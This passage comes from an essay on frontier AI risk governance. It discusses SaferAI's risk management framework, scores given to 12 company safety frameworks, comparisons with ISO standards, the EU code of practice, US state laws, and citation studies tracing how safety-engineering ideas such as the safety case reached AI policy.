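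### Linking a test score to a safeguard

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, proposed a way to use such estimates in a company's daily decisions. Most of them worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management. They noticed that developers' safety frameworks rarely referred to the risk-management literature. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary on the website AI Frontiers, made the same complaint and said that developers had given old ideas such as risk assessment new names, including "red-teaming" and "evaluations".

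Campos and colleagues propose that a company first set a risk tolerance, such as a 1% chance per year of causing $500 million of damage. The company then chooses a key risk indicator, which measures how dangerous the model is (for example, its score on a set of hacking exercises), and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work (for example, how hard it would be to steal the model). Any two of the risk tolerance, the model's danger and the quality of the safeguards determine the third.

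Suppose, using invented figures, that thieves would have a 5% chance each year of stealing an unsecured model and doing $500 million of damage with it. To meet a tolerance of 1%, the company's security has to stop four out of five of those thefts. If the next model is twice as dangerous, the security has to stop nine out of ten. If the company can't do that, it has to suspend development until it can.

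Campos and colleagues give their own fictional rule, in which a model that scores 60% on the hacking test Cybench requires a particular level of security to keep the risk below 1%. They admit in a footnote that such a link between a score and a risk is still hard to establish. They suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to complete before it gave criminals a certain advantage, then using those tasks as the test. The score would then be tied to harm outside the laboratory, provided the experts were right.

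They also want most of the work finished before the final training run begins, because better security takes a long time to build and staff are under less commercial pressure at that stage than just before a release. They recommend a named owner for each risk, a chief risk officer who does not make the risky decisions, a board committee and independent auditors. This structure largely follows the three lines model.

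People who favour borrowing from other industries disagree about which ones to use. Wisakanto and Campos both drew on nuclear power and aviation. The AI Frontiers commentary calls nuclear power a poor guide because its technology changes slowly. It recommends finance for risks that change fast, cybersecurity for risks that involve an opponent, and environmental regulation for harm that falls on outsiders. The choice matters particularly for probabilistic risk assessment, because a reactor's failure rates stay useful for decades, while an estimate of what criminals can do with a model may be out of date by the next release.

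### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

SaferAI then tested how closely developers' frameworks matched this advice. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published after making the promise in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria derived from the proposal by Campos and colleagues. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% on one it partly addressed, and 100% on one it met in exemplary detail. Vague promises, such as that the company "may consider" a pause, scored lower than firm ones.

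Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and eight of the 12 companies scored 20% or less. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing approach to each criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with every best existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
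| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The largest gap is in governance, where a company could improve a lot just by copying its competitors. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a role like chief risk officer in any detail. Analysing risks seems harder, because even the best existing practices combined would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. None committed to a process for discovering kinds of danger that nobody had listed.

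These scores measure written commitments, so a company that promised a lot and did little would score better than one with good private procedures and a short framework. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a company had set a threshold, not whether it was at the right level. Choosing between a score of 25% and 50% also required judgement, though they published their reasons for all 780 scores so that others could disagree. Because they focused on the wording of commitments, Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%. On AI Lab Watch, a website that covers a wider range of safety work, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%.

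SaferAI was not a neutral judge, because it had written the proposal behind the criteria and three of the people who wrote it also worked on the scoring. It had also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. A bigger problem is that they scored no airline or nuclear operator by the same method, so nobody knows what a good score would be. The results are strong evidence that the frameworks leave out much of what risk managers recommend, but they do not measure how dangerous the companies are.

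Frameworks also change. The study used Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which the company has since replaced.

### The Oxford comparison with international standards

Two months before the scoring study, a team led from the University of Oxford had compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with official standards in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025). The team mainly used the general standard ISO 31000, its AI version ISO/IEC 23894, the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 and the medical device standard ISO 14971. They gave no scores, and looked for lessons for both the frameworks and the standards.

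They found that the frameworks' thresholds were only implicitly connected to risk. The standards require companies to explain what a test result means for the likelihood and severity of harm, but the companies mostly went straight from the results of capability tests to a list of safeguards. A company's levels for different dangers may also not be comparable. For example, Anthropic's fourth level for biological and similar weapons may not represent the same amount of risk as its fourth level for AI research.

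The frameworks have some advantages over the standards. Some provide for reporting serious incidents and for stress tests by outsiders, which general risk standards rarely cover. Others use a quick test to decide whether a model needs a thorough one, which saves effort, or test a model together with the software users are likely to add to it. The standards are also slow to change. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the existing AI standards date from before general-purpose models became widespread.

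Anthropic, one of the few developers to name its source, says it loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A biosafety level specifies the precautions for a given kind of organism without setting a limit on the chance of an accident. Anthropic's levels work the same way, so the company borrowed from a part of an older field that does not use risk thresholds.

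The Oxford comparison and the scoring study found the same main weakness, but they are not fully independent because Siméon Campos of SaferAI co-wrote both.

### Three kinds of open problem

In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues published their longer survey, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They reviewed the stages of risk management and sorted the unsolved problems into three kinds, according to what was preventing a solution.

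- **Scientists do not agree on the answer.** A question such as how to tell whether a test has revealed everything a model can do would belong here. More research is the only remedy.
- **Frontier AI does not fit the established method, or developers' practice conflicts with it.** An example from the survey is how to define acceptable risk in a way that relates to actual harm. Capability thresholds do this poorly, especially for harms that a test of the model won't reveal, such as violations of people's rights.
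- **People agree on what to do but do not do it properly.** Standards already require an organisation to consider how people might foreseeably misuse its product, for instance, but most organisations do not list the possible misuses of their AI systems in any systematic way.

This classification is useful because different problems need different people to solve them. If a company could already write the list that is needed, more research will not help. The survey names who should work on each problem but, by design, proposes no solutions.

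It also describes a problem with comparing a new model only to existing ones. Many developers measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, but choose different baselines, such as their own last model or a competitor's. Many small increases can add up to a large one even if every developer stays within its limit, as with predicate creep in medical device regulation.

European railways have a similar-looking rule that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. But a new signalling system usually replaces an old one, while a new AI model often adds to the number in use.

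### Risk duties in the EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but providers that do not sign must demonstrate compliance another way.

The code divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts, which closely match the three lines model plus the board.

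| Duty in the code | Who can hold it | Counterpart in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership: managing the risks | Executives, who can pass parts of it to their teams | First line |
| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development | Second line |
| Assurance: checking that the process works | For example, a head of internal audit | Third line |
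| Oversight | A committee of the board or another independent body | Board of directors |

A provider may choose a different division if it suits the company better. The code does not name the three lines model, but the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence. Independent experts led the drafting in working groups. Markus Anderljung, who had written about risk thresholds with Koessler and Schuett, was a vice-chair of the group on company governance. Marta Ziosi, who later led the Oxford comparison, was a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment. People who knew the borrowed tools therefore helped write the code, but their involvement does not show which paper any clause came from.

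The code's treatment of acceptable risk is close to the compromise that Koessler and colleagues recommended. A provider must normally define risk tiers by model capabilities and may add estimates of risk. It must also explain why the risk is acceptable if a model stays within a given tier, and leave a safety margin. It must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each severe risk, but can use words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. The code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so each company has to decide on one, and the EU's AI Office can question its decision.

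### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly management-based regulation. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, use outside assessors and ensure that staff follow it. They must also explain how they incorporate national and international standards, which could lead companies to use the ISO standards, although the law doesn't require any particular standard.

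SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be, so it supplies only half of a risk threshold. The aviation rule specifies both the kind of accident and its maximum frequency.

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine also gives companies a reason to promise less. Of the state laws, California's has the clearest documented link to other industries, through the governor's working group. The group's report explains the law's emphasis on disclosure and reporting better than the contents of the frameworks, which companies had been writing since 2023.

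New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to a November 2026 article in the trade publication The Paypers, the act applies the same revenue limit, requires published frameworks, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with the 15 days California normally allows. Governor Kathy Hochul described the act as building on California's law when she signed it in December 2025, so its nearest documented source is another AI law rather than an older industry.

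Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Listed companies in the United States have long had to hire outside auditors for their accounts, and Campos and colleagues had cited that rule when they recommended external audits for AI developers. The similarity does not prove that the Illinois legislature took the idea from either the accounting rule or their recommendation.

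Outside auditors of company accounts can rely on detailed accounting rules, but the auditors in Illinois will have much less to check against if frameworks remain as vague as those that Stelling and colleagues scored. If a company has promised only that it "may consider" a pause, no auditor can find that it broke the promise.

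## How far citations and research agendas changed

Citations are one way to check whether researchers who borrow a safety case or a risk threshold have read the engineers who developed it. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often work on governing frontier AI cites regulation studies or safety engineering. The closest evidence comes from three 2025 studies, which looked at who writes papers together, what peer-reviewed papers are about, and what large companies and universities publish.

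### What three studies from 2025 measured

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject. They defined safety as research on aligning and controlling powerful AI systems, and ethics as research on fairness, accountability and the harm AI already does. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between two people in the same field, and that 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the fields. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors from the data, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 89.7%.

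The divide may be narrower than this suggests. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of those in the network had used keywords from both lists. That is hard to reconcile with the 83.1% figure unless the calculation leaves out most of these authors' collaborations.

Neither side of this divide is safety engineering or regulation studies. The data include no law reviews or safety journals, and they exclude preprints, where much of the borrowing first appeared. Roytburg and Miller also avoided citations, which they considered a noisy sign of intellectual influence. Their result is still somewhat relevant to the borrowing, because part of system safety reached AI researchers from the ethics side. Dobbe presented his lessons from Leveson at a conference on fairness and accountability, and the people Rismani interviewed about STPA worked on the social and ethical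 risks of machine learning. If the two sides rarely work together, people who study catastrophic risk could easily have missed both Dobbe's and Rismani's work.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed the topics of AI safety papers. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 candidates, then added 117 by following the references of 11 influential works. They kept 383 papers after screening and full reading. A map of the words that appear together in titles and abstracts showed four clusters: concerns about people and society, agents that learn by trial and error, systems that classify data, and defences against deliberate attack.

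Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that these clusters extend older safety work. For example, keeping a learning agent within limits resembles control engineering, and making a classifier cope with unfamiliar data resembles reliability engineering. These similarities do not show that AI researchers learned from the engineers, since two groups can solve similar problems separately. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recorded how often each paper had been cited, but not which works it cited.

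Leveson's distinction between safety and reliability makes the resemblance less impressive. The largest group of papers in the review dealt with noise and outliers, such as blurred images or mislabelled data. A model that handles these well is more reliable but could still be part of an unsafe system.

The review's rules may also have excluded much of the existing safety engineering research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out papers about a single application that offered no wider lesson, and safety engineers usually start from a single application. A paper also needed a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in its title, abstract or keywords, so the search would have missed one that mentioned only hazards or assurance. The search ended before the first papers on safety cases for frontier AI came out.

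The third study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), compared research from five AI companies and six American universities. It identified 1,178 papers about safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI written between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion or misinformation, where a model already in use could do serious harm.

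Strauss and colleagues use "AI governance research" in an unusual sense that includes technical work on making models safer. Their 11 institutions do not include Oxford, York or the Centre for the Governance of AI, where much of the borrowing took place. MIT is on the list, but they searched for terms such as "language model", which would not have found Leveson's work on other technologies. They counted citations only to measure influence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities.

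Strauss and colleagues found too little research on what happens after release, while Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases neglect the decisions developers make before and during training. Both criticisms suggest that researchers concentrate on the short period when a finished model is tested, whereas safety engineers follow a system from design to disposal.

### An original count of references

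This section's original count covers only two papers, both from 2026 and with complete reference lists. One is a survey of open problems by Ziosi and colleagues, who are mainly AI governance researchers. The other is a critique of AI safety cases by Feakins and colleagues, who are safety specialists at York.

A work counts as safety engineering if it is mainly about the safety, reliability or hazards of something other than AI. This includes textbooks, articles, standards, official inquiries and regulators' guidance. A work counts as regulation scholarship if it is research on how rules or regulators function outside AI. General works on risk management, many about insurance or business, have their own row. Works about self-driving cars or other autonomous systems count as AI. Duplicate entries count once.

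| | Survey of open problems | York critique |
|---|---|---|
| Works in the reference list | About 380 | 85 |
| Safety engineering outside AI | 27 (7%) | 31 (36%) |
| General risk management | 9 | 0 |
| Regulation scholarship outside AI | 0 | 0 |

The survey's 27 works include Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, the British nuclear regulator's safety principles, and the American reactor study that introduced probabilistic risk assessment to nuclear regulation. Only one of the 27, the standards guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, is also among the York paper's 31, which include nothing by Leveson. The papers' different subjects partly explain the small overlap, but it also shows that the label "safety engineering" is too broad to identify which ideas a researcher has encountered.

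Neither list contains any regulation scholarship from outside AI. The closest source in the survey is a 2006 article on why auditors struggle to stay independent of the companies that pay them. The survey draws on regulation studies only through legal and regulatory scholars who write about AI, including Kaminski and Karen Yeung, who asked whether Article 9 can handle risks to fundamental rights in the same way as risks to health.

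Citations in these lists also vary greatly in importance. Ziosi and colleagues cite ten works in a single sentence as evidence of an established literature on risk and safety. They cite Nick Pidgeon's 1991 article on safety culture only for the point that risk management helps organisations decide where to spend their resources. Safety specialists do this too. Feakins and colleagues cite John Downer's *Rational Accidents* only for the fact that engineers test propellers against bird strikes, though the book is about how the aviation industry makes and justifies its claims of extreme reliability.

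Two papers cannot represent a field, and both were likely to cite safety engineering, given their subjects. A paper on export controls for chips might cite none. Another person might classify some works differently, such as a workplace safety regulator's guide to risk. The zero for regulation scholarship depends especially on which papers were chosen, since "From Principles to Rules" (Schuett and others, 2024) cites decades of it.

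None of the first 42 notes in Dafoe's 2018 agenda cites either discipline; they cite economists, historians of technology, specialists in nuclear strategy and several blogs. Perrow and Sagan appear only later in the agenda, in connection with AI safety. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues cited at least 14 works of safety engineering from outside AI just to introduce the safety case and explain its history, including work by critics such as Leveson. The comparison is rough, because a paper on safety cases would naturally cite more of this work than a general agenda, but in 2018 nobody in the field had yet written such a paper.

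### How safety cases reached international reports

A researcher may also learn about an older discipline from an AI paper that cites it. The safety case is the best-documented example.

In 2016 Mark Sujan, Ibrahim Habli and three colleagues published a review of how British industries use safety cases and what hospitals could learn from them. Clymer and colleagues relied on it in 2024 when they introduced the safety case to AI researchers, and Buhl and colleagues cited it too. Feakins and colleagues point out that two international documents then used these AI papers to define the safety case: the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that Yoshua Bengio chairs and many governments support, and the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities. An official who followed the references in either document would find the AI papers first and reach the 2016 review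 only through them.

Habli is at both ends of this chain, as a co-author of the 2016 review and of the 2026 critique of the AI versions.

An international report on AI has good reason to prefer a definition adapted for AI, but citing adaptations can mislead readers when the original idea has changed. The International AI Safety Report also took up the "risk case", which Clymer and colleagues had recommended but Britain's Ministry of Defence had rejected. A reader who knew only the AI papers could mistake it for an accepted part of the method.

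A 2025 paper by Dillon Bowen and colleagues shows a more serious misunderstanding. It argues that AI companies should report test results from both before and after they add safeguards, and it uses the Ministry of Defence's 1997 standard to suggest that a developer with one convincing safety case can stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that British military equipment remains under review until it leaves service. They think the mistake may have come from the AI versions, which concentrate on the decision to deploy. They can't be sure, because Bowen and colleagues refer to both the AI papers and the ministry, and could equally have misread the standard.

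Later researchers have not relied only on these intermediaries. Ziosi and colleagues cite the AI papers on safety cases and at least five works on safety cases in other fields. The oldest of these is a 1998 paper on method by Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, the engineer who later helped develop Assurance 2.0.

### What the agendas asked

Research agendas list the questions people wanted to answer, including some that nobody has answered yet. The agendas of 2018, 2021 and 2026 differ in their questions and in who was supposed to answer them.

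| Year | Typical question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | What could start an international race to build advanced AI? | Political scientists and specialists in security |
| 2021 | Which problems most deserve legal scholars' time? | Lawyers, with help from moral philosophy |
| 2026 | How can a company's monitoring stay accurate as its models and users change? | Developers' safety teams and safety engineers |

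Dafoe asked readers to imagine that a leading AI laboratory expected to build a system with superhuman abilities in some strategic areas within 6 to 24 months. He asked what governments, companies and the public would need to know, and what agreements would keep countries from racing each other. Reflecting this concern, he spent about seven pages on international security and no more than one on public opinion and regulation combined.

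Dafoe's 2018 agenda contained the beginnings of the later work. Dafoe asked which institutional arrangements best promote AI safety, and whether outsiders would be able to see that a system was safe, since outside oversight would depend on it. Internal audit, safety cases and independent reviews are attempts to answer these questions. They were two questions among dozens, and Dafoe put them under the "technical landscape" without linking them to the industries that already inspect dangerous equipment.

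The Legal Priorities Project's January 2021 agenda dealt more with choosing problems than with solving them. This suited a group that wanted to persuade lawyers to switch topics, but it gave regulators and safety engineers little to work on.

By 2025 the questions had become much more specific. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute asked how to word the main claim of a safety case. In 2026 Ziosi and colleagues asked how companies could make safety documents reduce risk instead of only informing people about it, and how a system for reporting serious incidents could lead to repairs without overwhelming the regulator. They point out that monitoring mainly detects problems, so it reduces risk only if somebody acts on the findings.

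Ziosi and colleagues also named who should work on each problem. They assigned the accuracy of monitoring partly to "safety engineering experts" and also recommended them for keeping safeguards in line with real risks. Dafoe's 2018 list of disciplines did not include safety engineering.

In their 2026 survey, Ziosi and colleagues also largely drop the division between AI safety (the technology) and AI governance (the institutions). They discuss training data, filters, incident reports and release decisions as parts of a single process, as a safety engineer would. To keep the survey manageable, they leave out continuing duties such as communication, record-keeping and review, which other proposals group under "risk governance". This omits much of what safety scientists have learned about organisations, such as how bad news reaches a manager.

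The comparison is limited because Dafoe tried to map a whole field, while the 2026 survey deals only with risk management. Researchers may still be studying arms races and the balance of power in other papers. The change in questions therefore shows that a new area of work has developed, but it does not show that the new area has replaced the old one.

### Where the authors worked

In the acknowledgements of his 2018 agenda, Dafoe thanked Holden Karnofsky, who later paid for the case studies of other industries, and Rose Hadshar and Robert Trager, who each wrote or co-wrote some of them. He also thanked Matthijs Maas, Cullen O'Keefe and Jade Leung, who all later worked for the Legal Priorities Project or sat on its board, and Duncan Snidal, a political scientist whose research on standard-setting Cihon used in 2019.

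People already close to the field did much of the borrowing by studying other industries. This may help explain why so many early papers describe another industry's tool accurately but contain little about how its users argue over it. Someone who reads about the three lines model for a few months will learn how it works but may not hear how often a bank's risk department gives way to its traders.

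Several of the people who brought legal training into AI governance worked at AI companies or governance institutes instead of law faculties. When the Legal Priorities Project was announced, its four founders had links to Harvard, MIT, Goethe University Frankfurt, a Mexican university, OpenAI and the governance group at Oxford. By the end of 2022, three of the project's five board members worked at OpenAI or the Centre for the Governance of AI.

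Buhl and colleagues all worked at one institute, while the 2026 survey lists authors from 16 organisations, including Oxford's AI governance initiative, two groups at MIT, and several non-profits such as SaferAI. None of the organisations is a safety engineering department or a law faculty. The closest to regulation studies is probably the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, which has long studied the effects of regulation from a free-market perspective. However, an affiliation does not show how a person was trained, and somebody at SaferAI could have spent years in the nuclear industry.

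An appendix by Feakins and colleagues, which lists 13 documents on safety cases and the organisation behind each, gives a similar picture. The UK's AI Security Institute produced or co-produced five, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Apollo Research and Anthropic produced two each, and none came from a university engineering department. This is partly because the list was limited to work from that institute, two AI safety organisations and the frontier companies, along with anything the International AI Safety Report had cited. Habli's own safety case framework from York is not on the list.

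Mixed teams became more common late in the period. Feakins and colleagues combine safety engineering and law, and Morgan is at York Law School. The group that reviewed Google DeepMind's scheming case included Bloomfield and people from machine learning and AI governance. No one from law or safety engineering had such a role in the 2018 agenda.

### Law reviews and safety journals

Judging from the works in these bibliographies, law journals took up AI earlier than safety journals did. Kaminski's critique of risk regulation appeared in the *Boston University Law Review* in 2023, and Schuett's study of Article 9 appeared in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*. Both deal mainly with AI in general. Articles specifically about frontier models were still more likely to appear as preprints or institute reports than in journals.

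Safety and risk journals are much less visible. The 2026 survey cites nine articles from five of them, including *Safety Science* and *Reliability Engineering & System Safety*, and none of the nine is about AI. These journals may have published relevant articles that were overlooked or not needed for the survey. *Risk Analysis* has published at least two, Schuett's on internal audit at frontier developers and Coglianese and Crum's on "leashes" as an approach to AI regulation.

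Slow academic publishing is one reason for the gap. Feakins and colleagues report that none of the AI safety case papers they cite had gone through formal peer review, which they attribute to how quickly the field moves. Of the seven peer-reviewed papers the Legal Priorities Project had accepted in 2022, five were book chapters and two were journal articles.

Preprints let researchers respond to a new model within weeks, but they also let a paper on safety cases appear without a safety engineer reviewing it. A reviewer at a safety journal would probably have recognised the risk case and asked about its history. Instead, that criticism came two years later, after an international report had repeated the idea.
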